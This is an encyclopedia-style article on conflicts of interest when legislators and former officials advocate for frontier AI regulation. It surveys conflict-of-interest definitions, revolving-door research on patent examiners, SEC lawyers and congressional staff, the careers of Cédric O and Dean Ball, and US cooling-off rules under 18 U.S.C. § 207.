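# Conflicts of interest in legislators' and former officials' advocacy for AI regulation

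## What counts as a conflict of interest in AI policy

A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money or a better job, will unduly influence a person's judgment about a primary interest, which is the duty their role exists to serve. The concept comes from the law of trustees, and medicine and government have since built large bodies of rules on it. It now matters in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) because legislators and former officials in the United States, Britain and France are calling for laws to control the most powerful AI systems. Some of them could gain from those laws through a job with a company that has to comply, a post in the agency that enforces the rules, more power for the committee on which they sit, or campaign money from donors who favour regulation. Whether a person stands to gain from a law does not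 settle whether they are right about the danger.

### What AI safety laws require

AI regulation ranges from limits on chatbots for children to rules against biased hiring software. Companies and advocates have the most at stake in proposals about frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The mildest requirement is a published safety plan, often called a safety framework, in which the developer explains how it will look for dangerous capabilities and limit them. Incident reporting requires the developer to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. In audits, outsiders check whether the company follows its plan. A few proposals go further and would let a government stop the release of a model it judges unsafe.

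American states acted on AI regulation before Congress did. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, which centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Stricter state bills failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the think tank CSIS of developments up to June 2026, found that the measures that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice.

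The most developed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026 with five original cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. Its duties vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to an announcement on Capitol Releases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the bill grew out of a much wider draft, the Great American AI Act, that also covered workforce training and international standards. Over seven weeks of consultation, the sponsors narrowed its preemption, meaning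 the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject.

Senators were negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models, companies could challenge that decision in federal court, and the law would override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by mid-September. On November 19, three House members released the outline of another bipartisan bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of these proposals had become law by the end of November.

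Britain took a less strict approach. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with the companies and had no statutory power to block a model's release. In France, the main rules come from the European Union's AI Act.

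### The definition and its three parts

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. Spevick (2003), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, applied the definition to studies funded by drug companies and asked whether sponsors would begin to set the research agenda. The same concern applies to those who pay for policy advice. In 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine revised Thompson's definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. It referred to circumstances that create a risk of undue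 influence, which makes it clearer that someone can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong.

A legislator's primary interest is harder to name than a doctor's, because much of politics consists of arguing about what the public interest is. On AI, it would be something like laws that reduce real dangers enough to justify their drawbacks, but people of good faith disagree about both the dangers and the drawbacks.

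Secondary interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, family or colleagues. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and to regulate fairly. The National Academies committee added that money is not necessarily more corrupting than the other interests. This focus on money leaves an important gap in AI policy, where several possible gains, such as a seat on a new commission or a larger role for one's own committee, cannot be measured in money.

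A secondary interest creates a conflict when it risks unduly influencing how someone serves the primary interest. No formula gives the point at which influence becomes undue, but the committee offered a way to grade conflicts. The risk of influence rises with the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship behind it, and the discretion the person has. The possible harm depends on the importance of the primary interest, how many people the decision affects, and how closely others review it. For example, one legislator might accept a train fare from an AI safety charity to speak at a conference, while another drafts a bill's audit clause during job talks with an auditing firm. Both have a secondary interest, but the second legislator's is worth more, her relationship is closer, and she has discretion over a clause that could bring the firm business.

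### Why a conflict can exist when judgment is sound

A conflict of interest exists whether or not it sways the person who has it. People accused of one often reply that they would never let a private interest sway them, which may be true but does not remove the conflict. The National Academies committee cited research suggesting that even small gifts can affect decisions without the recipient noticing. Influence is even harder for outsiders to judge, since they can rarely establish a motive and a serious attempt would intrude on the privacy of everyone involved.

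Thompson has since applied the same reasoning to government, with the political scientist Archon Fung. In one of their examples, recounted in the Ash Center's *Avoiding conflict over conflicts of interest*, journalists and critics raised possible conflicts over Hillary Clinton's work with her family's foundation. Clinton answered that she had always been honest and that her work for the American people had guided her as secretary of state. Fung and Thompson find this answer insufficient even if she was honest, because officials can deceive themselves about their own motives and the public cannot check them.

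A more demanding version of the reply is "judge my decision, not my finances." The committee answered that most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This problem is acute in AI policy, because forecasts about future models can be untestable until the harm occurs or fails to occur. But an argument for a law is at least public, so others can examine its merits in a way they cannot examine a doctor's private choice of drug.

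### Actual, apparent and potential conflicts

Government codes commonly divide conflicts into three types. The standard account comes from guidelines for public officials that the OECD (2003), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted for its members. Suppose a member of parliament sits on a committee that is writing rules for AI audits. If she owns shares in an auditing firm that would win business from the rules, she has an *actual* conflict, because the shares could improperly influence her work. If newspapers report that she owns the shares but she sold them years ago, the conflict is only *apparent*. If she owns the shares but sits on the fisheries committee instead, the conflict is *potential*, and would become actual if she moved to the AI committee. The OECD (2026) still teaches these three types but calls apparent conflicts "perceived."

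The Institute of Medicine's committee objected to distinguishing actual from perceived conflicts for two reasons. The distinction suggests that a conflict is real only once someone has given in to it, which is already misconduct. It also invites loose accusations, because almost any connection looks suspicious to somebody. The first objection does not really apply to the OECD's version, in which an actual conflict requires only an interest that *could* distort an official's work. If the interest has done so, the OECD guidelines also treat the matter as misconduct, abuse of office or corruption. The second objection is stronger, and more so in politics than in medicine, because a legislator's opponents have their own reasons for finding connections suspicious.

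### Bias, corruption, capture and conviction

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that can bias a person's judgment, though it does not always do so. Bias can also have other causes. For example, a software engineer who enters parliament may put too much faith in technical fixes even with no prospect of money or a job.

Corruption requires an act, so holding shares in an AI company is not corrupt in itself. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) quotes a bipartisan task force that drew the line where officials use the influence of their position for their own financial gain. Trading a vote for shares would cross that line.

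Regulatory capture, by contrast, is a fault in the rules or the regulator, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. It can happen without any official having a conflict of interest, for instance when an agency lacks the staff to question the figures that companies supply. CSIS found that successful state laws mirrored industry practice. On its own, that pattern is equally consistent with capture and with cautious legislators starting from measures they knew to be workable.

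People with any of these interests can still be sincere. A legislator who has warned about AI for a decade, and believes what she says, may also be the obvious candidate for a post that her own bill creates. Some hard choices involve no secondary interest. A member whose district depends on a new data centre, and who thinks the models trained there are dangerous, has obligations to both her constituents and the wider public. Ethicists call this a conflict of obligation, because either duty could reasonably count as the primary interest.

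### Why legislators are a hard case

Most conflict rules are designed for people whose job is to be neutral. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, and another judge hears it. The OECD guidelines ask officials to be disinterested and to keep party-political preferences out of decisions on individual cases. Legislators are different because voters choose them for their preferences, and nobody can temporarily take their place.

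The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Rules and Manual* requires every member to vote on each question unless the member has "a direct personal or pecuniary interest" in it, a clause that dates from 1789. Proposals to make members sell conflicting assets, or to bar them from voting, failed because they were considered impractical or unreasonable. According to the House Ethics Committee, barring a member from voting would deny a whole constituency a voice on the issue. The committee also points out that members legislate across the entire economy, so their votes could affect almost any asset they hold, and that they often share their constituents' economic interests, which may be why those constituents elected them. A farmer who votes on farm subsidies is the familiar example, and a former chip engineer who represents a district full of chip engineers is in a similar position.

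The House instead relies on disclosure and leaves voters to judge. Members report their investments, income and liabilities each year. Fung and Thompson warn that disclosure will often be insufficient. In AI policy, these reports don't cover a member's hope of a future appointment, and a member who does not intend to run again has little to fear from voters.

Former officials can no longer vote on legislation or misuse their office, but they keep the authority, contacts and inside knowledge they gained from it. The OECD guidelines say that they should not take improper advantage of a position they once held, and that negotiating a future job while still in office is widely regarded as a conflict. A former minister's interests are therefore relevant both to the advice he gives now and to the decisions he made in office when he already had his next job in view.

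### Four interests, for and against regulation

Four kinds of secondary interest come up repeatedly in the debate over AI laws. The examples in the table are invented.

| Interest | What the advocate could gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Later employment | A paid role, after leaving office, with an organisation that has a stake in AI rules | A technology minister makes audits compulsory and a year after leaving office joins the board of an auditing firm |
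| Prospective office | A public post that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet fills | A senator close to retirement writes a bill to set up an AI safety commission, and colleagues mention her as its first chair |
| Institutional interest | More authority, budget or standing for the body to which the advocate belongs | A committee chair argues that his committee, and not its rival, should oversee AI |
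| Political funding | Campaign money, or spending by outside groups, from people who want a particular law | A candidate promises a power to stop unsafe models, and a super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit but may not coordinate that spending with her) advertises on her behalf |

Jobs and donations tend to leave records, though some appear late, while the hope of being appointed to an office leaves no record until someone makes the appointment. Institutional interest is the most ambiguous of the four, because a chair who seeks jurisdiction over AI may simply believe that his committee has the expertise and that he is doing his duty. The National Academies committee thought that payments to an individual may create more concern than support for a whole institution. The same ordering seems reasonable here, because power for a committee is usually a weaker temptation than a salary.

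All four can also give someone a reason to oppose regulation. A member who votes against audits may later lobby for a developer, or benefit from advertising that AI investors pay for, and a state official who fights a federal law may be protecting the state's own authority. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports arguments on each side. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he said it would give China the lead. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, who wants states to keep their powers, complained that Congress had "fiddled under the influence of big tech lobbyists." Cochrane alleges that an interest lies behind Congress's inaction, but his remark is no more evidence about any particular member than a similar remark about a supporter of regulation would be.

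AI companies do not uniformly oppose regulation. NPR reported that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently supported letting independent watchdogs assess how the companies develop their models. It also reported that Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology industry group, wanted AI regulated mainly at the federal level and objected to the spread of state laws. A federal bill that overrides state laws can add some duties for developers and remove others. A legislator who votes for such a bill may please safety campaigners, developers, or both, so the label "pro-regulation" is weak evidence of whose interests the vote serves.

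## How the prospect of a later job could change an official's position

Officials who hope to work in the AI industry have a reason to favour weaker rules, which might please a future employer. They also have a reason to favour stricter or more complicated rules, which make people who understand them more valuable. Sometimes the hope of a job changes nothing, because companies hire people who already agreed with them. Economists have looked for these patterns among patent examiners, government lawyers, bank regulators and congressional staff, and the results differ by occupation.

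### Leniency, expertise and selection

Critics of the revolving door usually suspect that an official is lenient with a company, which later offers her a job. Economists call this quid pro quo or rent seeking. It can happen without a bargain, because an official may avoid annoying firms where she might later apply for a job. For example, an adviser on AI policy might drop an audit requirement that developers dislike.

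The prospect of a later job could also make an official stricter. An official who hopes to join an auditing firm would please it by being strict towards developers, and a safety charity might want to hire someone who fought for a strong audit rule.

An official who expects to work for a regulated company may still have reason to be tough on it. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, modelled a regulator who might later work in the industry she oversees. The skills she builds to attract an employer may also make her better at regulating, and she may enforce rules more aggressively to show the firm her ability. Salant (1995), in *Behind the Revolving Door*, defended the practice for its effect on investment. In his model, firms have little incentive to invest when their managers and regulators serve the same fixed terms. Staggered terms and the chance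 of a later job can improve firms' performance, because each side can respond to what the other has done. This argument gives no direct reason to expect stricter rules.

Liberty Street Economics (2015), the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, describes a later version of the expertise argument, "regulatory schooling", in which officials may favour complex rules because learning them raises their future pay. Complex rules are not necessarily strict. A long reporting template may never stop the release of a dangerous model, while a one-sentence ban could do so without creating much work for specialists. An official who wanted to sell her expertise would therefore have more reason to support detailed audits and safety frameworks than a simple prohibition.

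Because of selection effects, an official could take a job at a company even if the prospect of that job never changed their position. Companies may recruit people whose views already suit them, and people may apply to companies they admire. Employers may also pick the most capable officials, who would have done better work in government anyway.

### An invented example

Suppose an official must choose between a lenient and a strict rule for AI developers. If she chooses the lenient rule, she has a 30% chance of an industry job that pays $200,000 more than she would otherwise earn, an expected gain of $60,000. If she chooses the strict rule, fewer companies will want to hire her, but those that do will need her expertise more. She then has a 20% chance of earning an extra $400,000, an expected gain of $80,000. If she cared only about expected income, she would choose the strict rule.

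Small changes to these invented figures reverse the result:

| Assumption | Lenient rule | Strict rule | Which pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% × $200,000 = $60,000 | 20% × $400,000 = $80,000 | Strict, by $20,000 |
| The strict rule annoys more employers | 30% × $200,000 = $60,000 | 15% × $400,000 = $60,000 | Neither |
| It annoys even more of them | 30% × $200,000 = $60,000 | 10% × $400,000 = $40,000 | Lenient, by $20,000 |
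| Expertise is worth less | 30% × $200,000 = $60,000 | 20% × $250,000 = $50,000 | Lenient, by $10,000 |
| Employers reward leniency more often | 45% × $200,000 = $90,000 | 20% × $400,000 = $80,000 | Lenient, by $10,000 |

With the starting salaries, she gains twice as much from getting the job under the strict rule, so that rule offers the higher expected gain as long as her chance of getting the job is more than half what it would be under the lenient rule. An official who prefers a likely raise to a larger but less likely one might still choose leniency. Outsiders cannot estimate these chances nearly precisely enough, and the official probably can't either. Knowing that she hoped for an industry job therefore does not show whether that hope made her favor the strict rule or the lenient one.

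Officials' positions can also be linked to their later jobs through selection, when companies hire more of the officials who already agreed with them. In a hypothetical case, 100 officials sincerely support a lenient rule, 100 sincerely support a strict one, and none would change position for money. Companies hire 30 from the lenient group and 20 from the strict group, so 60% of those hired supported leniency. A critic who looked only at those 50 might wrongly conclude that the prospect of a job had led officials to support the lenient rule.

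### Whether employers pay for knowledge or contacts

An official's incentives depend on what future employers want from her. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) separated the value of knowledge from that of contacts by studying former congressional staff who became lobbyists. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who once worked for that senator still knows how Congress operates but loses a contact in power. If clients were paying only for her knowledge, her revenue should stay the same.

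When a senator left office, the revenue of lobbyists connected to that senator fell by 24%, immediately and for the long term. In a 2011 version of their study, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimated the loss at about $182,000 a year for each affected lobbyist, based on median revenue. They followed lobbyists in half-year periods from 1998 to 2008 and compared those who lost a connection with those whose connections stayed in office, allowing for differences between parties and chambers. Their data included 88 lobbyists who lost a connection in the Senate and 145 who lost one in the House. The drop was substantial for lobbyists connected to members of the most powerful committees, such as Senate Finance. The researchers found no statistically significant effect when the departing member had sat on none of these committees.

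This is good evidence that contacts are worth money, but the study did not measure which policies the lobbyists had supported when they worked in Congress. An official who expects to sell her contacts needs to stay on good terms with powerful colleagues, which could lead her to support or oppose an AI bill depending on their view of it.

### Patent examiners and government lawyers

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about one million patent decisions to the examiners who made them and to the law firms that later hired some of them. Examiners who left for private practice granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them than to other firms, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate.

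The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field, so examiners could not have produced this result by choosing easy applications from favoured firms. But an examiner might have approved a firm's applications and later joined it because she thought its work was good. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested this by looking at firms that examiners might have joined but didn't. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring more examiners. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners had lowered their standards.

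The researchers emphasise that none of this requires an explicit agreement. It does require an official with wide discretion over a decision that benefits an identifiable firm. An employee of a future AI agency who decides whether one developer's safety framework is adequate would be in a similar position. A legislator who argues for an AI bill is much further from that position, because the bill would affect every developer and needs many other votes to pass.

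Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, showed almost the opposite pattern. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) examined whether lawyers who later joined private firms had been tougher or softer while in government. The 2014 version covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases of accounting misrepresentation between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case accompanied the civil one, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

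As a group, lawyers who left for law firms obtained higher damages than their colleagues, but their other results were no different. Those who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been noticeably tougher. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile of specialisation rather than the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. This fits Che's argument, since a firm that defends companies against the SEC has good reason to want a lawyer who has shown she can win such cases.

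Better lawyers might have won more and received more job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the result held, but these are imperfect measures of ability. They also found some weaker enforcement among future specialists based in Washington and among those who joined firms with many former SEC employees. A larger gap is that they could not see cases the SEC investigated and then dropped, where leniency would be easiest to hide. They did not study how the SEC writes its rules.

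### People who write rules and laws

Advocacy for an AI law is closer to writing rules than to enforcing them, and there is less evidence on how job prospects affect rule-writing. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes the most relevant study, which examined the employment records of 22 million federal employees over two decades. Certain limits on later work apply only to employees whose salaries exceed a threshold. An unusually large number of employees earned just below it, which suggests that some deliberately stayed there to avoid the limits. Regulators just below the threshold pursued fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules.

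That supports the leniency argument for rules as well as individual cases. But officials who hold down their salaries to avoid restrictions on later work are probably unusually keen to leave, so they may not behave like officials who have only a vague idea that industry might hire them one day.

Evidence from banking suggests that banks hire regulators for their expertise rather than to reward leniency. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) tracked people as they moved into and out of regulatory jobs. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left for banks when enforcement was intense, but more people moved in both directions at those times. The paper considers this inconsistent with quid pro quo and consistent with "regulatory schooling", in which regulators make rules stricter or more complex to create demand for their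 expertise. However, banks need more compliance staff when enforcement is tough, whatever the reason for it. The figures therefore show demand for expertise, but not that any regulator set out to create it.

In *Exit Strategy*, Shepherd and You (2019) studied congressional staffers, who help to write laws, and identified 4,520 employed between 2001 and 2014 who later became lobbyists. They compared each office that employed these future lobbyists with its own record in other years and with other offices. House members with more future lobbyists on their staff sponsored more bills and scored higher on an index of legislative effectiveness. The study found no such link in the Senate.

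Shepherd and You estimate that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of future lobbyists on a House member's staff, or 0.34 staffers, raised the member's effectiveness score by 20%. Their regression seems to imply an increase of only about 1%, because it measures the score in logarithms and the coefficient they use is 0.0317. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. For instance, the extra productivity in a staffer's last term disappeared when her boss had left office unexpectedly, such as through an election defeat or death. A staffer who doesn't know she will soon need a job can't time her best work for the months before she leaves.

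The offices that employed future lobbyists also sponsored more bills on health, the environment and domestic commerce, and had more contact with lobbying firms. Shepherd and You did not measure whether the bills were strict or lenient. They think direct favours to a future employer are difficult in Congress, because staff answer to members who want re-election and no single office decides the outcome. If their results carry over to AI, staff who want lobbying careers may encourage their bosses to introduce more AI bills of every kind, since many clients now care about the subject. That would increase the attention Congress gives to AI without making its members consistently more or less favourable to regulation.

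### How many former officials work in the AI industry

No comparable study exists for AI. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) gives a partial count, listing over 100 former senior staff of the Biden administration who had gone to AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The organisation searched for former executive-branch employees who worked for such companies or sat on their boards, judged seniority by their titles and the scope of their work, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

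The count shows that such moves are common enough for a future official to expect opportunities in the industry. It does not give the proportion of officials who take them, because the organisation has not published how many senior officials it could have included. It also does not compare the industry with others. That comparison would probably matter, because *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* examined top executives and directors at 12,869 firms and found that more than half of the firms had at least one who had worked for a federal agency.

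The tracker's broad definition of an AI company includes chip makers, defence firms, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients, and investment firms that prominently back AI start-ups. A former official who advises a venture capital fund may have very different interests from one who writes policy for a frontier developer. The tracker also does not record what each person said about AI regulation while in government, so it cannot show whether any of them changed position.

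The Revolving Door Project is open about its view that AI companies are "hedging their bets" by hiring people who may return to power under a Democratic president. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, describes the revolving door as a tool the industry uses to pursue lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The organisation acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed some officials out of government, but argues that they could have found work elsewhere. Its stance is a reason to check how it chose the entries on its list, though it does not make the individual entries wrong. The same would be true of an AI company's list of officials who had joined safety charities.

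### Cédric O, from French minister to Mistral

Unlike a count, an individual career can show what someone said before and after a move. Cédric O advised the French president and prime minister on the digital economy from May 2017 to March 2019, then served as the minister responsible for digital affairs until May 2022. He founded a company, Nopeunteo, in July 2022, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024). Through it he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral AI, a French developer of general-purpose models, in April 2023, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. The Mistral dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the transcript of a May 13, 2026 parliamentary hearing at which O testified under oath.

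In 2022, while still a minister, O told a technology conference in New York that "we need more regulation" and that he would accept different rules in Europe and America to get it. The following year he helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies claimed that the EU's AI Act "would jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty." Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, compared these statements and called his earlier views "completely different." It also cited reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million.

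PYMNTS reported that Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly accused O and Mistral of influencing the government's position to try to weaken the law. Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence* reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, then the digital minister, denied the allegations and pointed to the ethics authority's work in preventing conflicts of interest. That authority had restricted O's lobbying and shareholdings after he left office. In June 2024 it confirmed that it had opened a file on him, which is not a finding that he broke any rule.

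O told the 2026 inquiry that his positions had not changed "one iota," and offered to send quotations to prove it. He said the original AI Act was balanced because it regulated risky uses of AI, and that he opposed the rules negotiators later added for powerful models regardless of their use. He also regretted the delay of obligations for high-risk uses, particularly those involving children. By then he ran a company selling educational AI products to parents, and he told the Assemblée nationale that such rules were not good for his business but should apply to it anyway.

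O's explanation partly fits the dates. He said the provisions he objected to appeared in September 2023, while Corporate Europe Observatory dates the European Parliament's move to June 2023. He had left office more than a year before either date. Someone can support a law on risky uses and oppose a later clause on powerful models. Still, the two statements differ in emphasis. In New York, he was willing to let European rules diverge from American ones, whereas the letter's main complaint was that Europe's rules would damage European competitiveness.

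O could not have been hoping for a job at Mistral when he spoke as a minister in 2022, because the company did not yet exist. Electron Libre reported that he had been open about wanting to work in the private sector, but a public call for more regulation would have been an odd way to please technology companies in general. His position in 2023 raises a more direct concern, because he then owned part of a company that the disputed rules would affect. In 2026 he supported rules that would burden his new business, which is some evidence that he was sincere, although strict rules can also help a company that is better prepared for them than its competitors.

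### Dean Ball, from the White House to OpenAI

Dean Ball was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which the president announced on July 23, 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) calls him a co-author of the plan, while Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a much less friendly profile, says he was its main drafter. After leaving government, he worked at the foundation, a think tank, and on June 18, 2026, he announced he was joining OpenAI. He was due to start on July 6 as head of a new team that would work on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance.

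Ball gave his reasons in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He expected AI companies to make or shape some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and felt he could not develop his ideas further without working inside one. He had been thinking about this for "a few months" when OpenAI approached him. If that is right, the prospect of this job arose well after he worked on the Action Plan.

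Ball's published views before and after the move are fairly similar, accepting that AI poses real dangers and favouring a limited role for government. In an interview with Wiblin published in December 2025, he called AI-assisted bioweapons research "a real threat model, obviously," but argued that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive." In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, published on OpenAI's website in August 2026, Ball (2026) wrote that a "small but serious category of risks" required collective action, which should be "as narrow and modest as possible."

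One apparent change in Dean Ball's position concerns competition between countries. He helped an administration write the Action Plan, whose full title began "Winning the Race," but in September 2026 Berruezo (2026) quoted him rejecting the idea of a race in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*. Because Ball was writing for an administration, the plan's title may never have expressed his own opinion. He has said that he adjusts the tone of his public statements to his role.

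OpenAI could have hired Ball for views he already held, which would explain most of this record without any change of mind. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he and OpenAI's leaders shared many objectives and values, and "that's why I took the job." A company that wanted a policy chief who took catastrophic risks seriously but preferred narrow regulation could have found those opinions in his earlier work. A more general hope of working in the industry could still have influenced him earlier, but these statements can be explained without it.

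OpenAI's reasons for hiring Dean Ball could also be interpreted in more than one way. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, praised his thinking about risk and governance and said that the company would benefit from his disagreement. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI had gained someone who knows government. The Next Web's *Ahead of its IPO, OpenAI hires Trump's AI-policy architect* (2026) linked the appointment to the company's planned stock-market listing. His expertise and his contacts would both be useful to OpenAI. One way to distinguish between them, suggested by the method Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used on lobbyists, would be to see whether his value to the company falls once the officials he worked with leave office.

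Ball made his independence a condition of taking the job. OpenAI would have no right to approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and he could disagree publicly with its leaders. He listed exceptions, such as litigation and confidential product plans. These terms protect him from direct instructions about what to write, but he still works for a company that would have to comply with many of the laws he discusses.

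## What former ministers, legislators and officials may not do

Most post-employment rules let former officials take a job, and mainly limit whom they may contact in government on an employer's behalf, and for how long. American law let Dean Ball move from White House AI policy to OpenAI, and British rules let Rishi Sunak, prime minister until July 2024, become a paid adviser to Anthropic, another frontier developer. These temporary limits, known as cooling-off periods, reduce the pressure former officials can put on their old colleagues, but do much less to stop the hope of a job from affecting officials' decisions while they are still in office.

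### The American bans on contact

The main American rule is section 207 of the federal criminal code. An archived guide from the Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 207*, explains that none of the section's seven restrictions stops anyone from accepting a job with any employer. Instead, most of them make it an offence for former officials to communicate with, or appear before, certain people in government on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence them. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials* sets different periods for different positions:

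| Former position | Whom they may not try to influence for someone else | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Senator | Members and staff of both houses of Congress | Two years |
| House member | Members and staff of both houses of Congress | One year |
| Senior Senate staff | Senators and Senate staff | One year |
| Senior staff of a House member | That member and the member's staff | One year |
| Senior House committee staff | The committee's members and staff, and anyone who sat on it in the staffer's last year | One year |
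| Vice president, cabinet secretaries and top White House staff | Their former agency, and senior appointees across the executive branch | Two years |
| Other senior executive officials | Their former department or agency | One year |
| Any executive employee, on a matter involving specific parties that they worked on personally and substantially | Any federal department, agency or court | Permanent |
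| Any executive employee, on a matter involving specific parties that was pending under their responsibility in their last year | Any federal department, agency or court | Two years |

The permanent ban covers little AI policy work. It applies only to matters, such as contracts or investigations, that involved a specific party when the official worked on them. For example, an official who negotiated an agreement letting the government test OpenAI's models before release could never represent OpenAI, or anyone else outside government, before a federal agency on that agreement. If she had instead written a rule for every frontier developer, the permanent ban would not apply. The AI Action Plan that Ball helped write was general policy of this kind.

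The one-year ban on former senior executive officials covers general policy too, but only at their old agency. A former senior official at the Commerce Department could not ask Commerce to soften an audit rule during that year, but she could take the same request to Congress the day after she left. Former members of Congress may not ask their old colleagues for official action on any matter, whether it is a bill on AI safety or a grant to one company.

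### Advice behind the scenes, op-eds and campaigns

*Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment* (2024), by the House Committee on Ethics, gives the clearest explanation of what these words mean in practice. The committee wrote it for House members, but the law uses nearly the same wording for senators. In one example, a former member phones a current member to ask her to meet a client. He would break the law even if he did not attend the meeting, because the request is itself an attempt to influence official action. In another, a current member asks a former member what her client thinks of a bill. The former member may not answer, although she may be able to pass the question to a colleague who is not under a ban.

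However, former members may start advising clients on how to lobby Congress the day they leave, provided that nobody openly uses their name. The committee reasons that current officials cannot be swayed by someone whose involvement they don't know about. This reasoning addresses the influence of friendship and standing, but not the value of inside knowledge. A former committee chair could tell an AI company which members worry about biological weapons, which worry about jobs, and what wording might win over both groups. A lobbyist who is not subject to a ban could then use the advice.

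A former member can break the law without being paid. In the committee's example, a former member asks a current one to support funding for a friend's non-profit organisation. This is illegal even though the organisation is not his client and pays him nothing. An unpaid call for an AI safety charity would therefore be as illegal as a paid call for a developer. Employees of accredited universities are exempt when they act for the university, so a former member could run a university's AI policy centre and lobby for it immediately. Former members may also testify under oath and make unpaid statements based on special knowledge of a subject.

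Neither the law nor the committee's guidance mentions newspaper articles. The offence requires a communication to, or an appearance before, a defined group of officials, and an op-ed for the general public seems to be neither. The same reasoning applies to podcasts, speeches and television advertisements. A former senator who emailed her op-ed to old colleagues for a client would run a much greater risk of committing the offence. But a former senator could apparently spend her whole cooling-off period campaigning in public for or against an AI bill, even if a company with a stake in it paid her salary.

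The Justice Department enforces section 207. Each violation can bring up to a year in prison, or five years if it was wilful. As of December 2024, the maximum fine was $122,480 or the payment the person received for the illegal contact, whichever was greater.

### When members must reveal job talks

The contact bans begin when someone leaves office, but a prospective job could influence them well before that. The STOCK Act of 2012 therefore requires members of Congress to report negotiations for a private job within three business days, though the House and Senate apply the rule differently.

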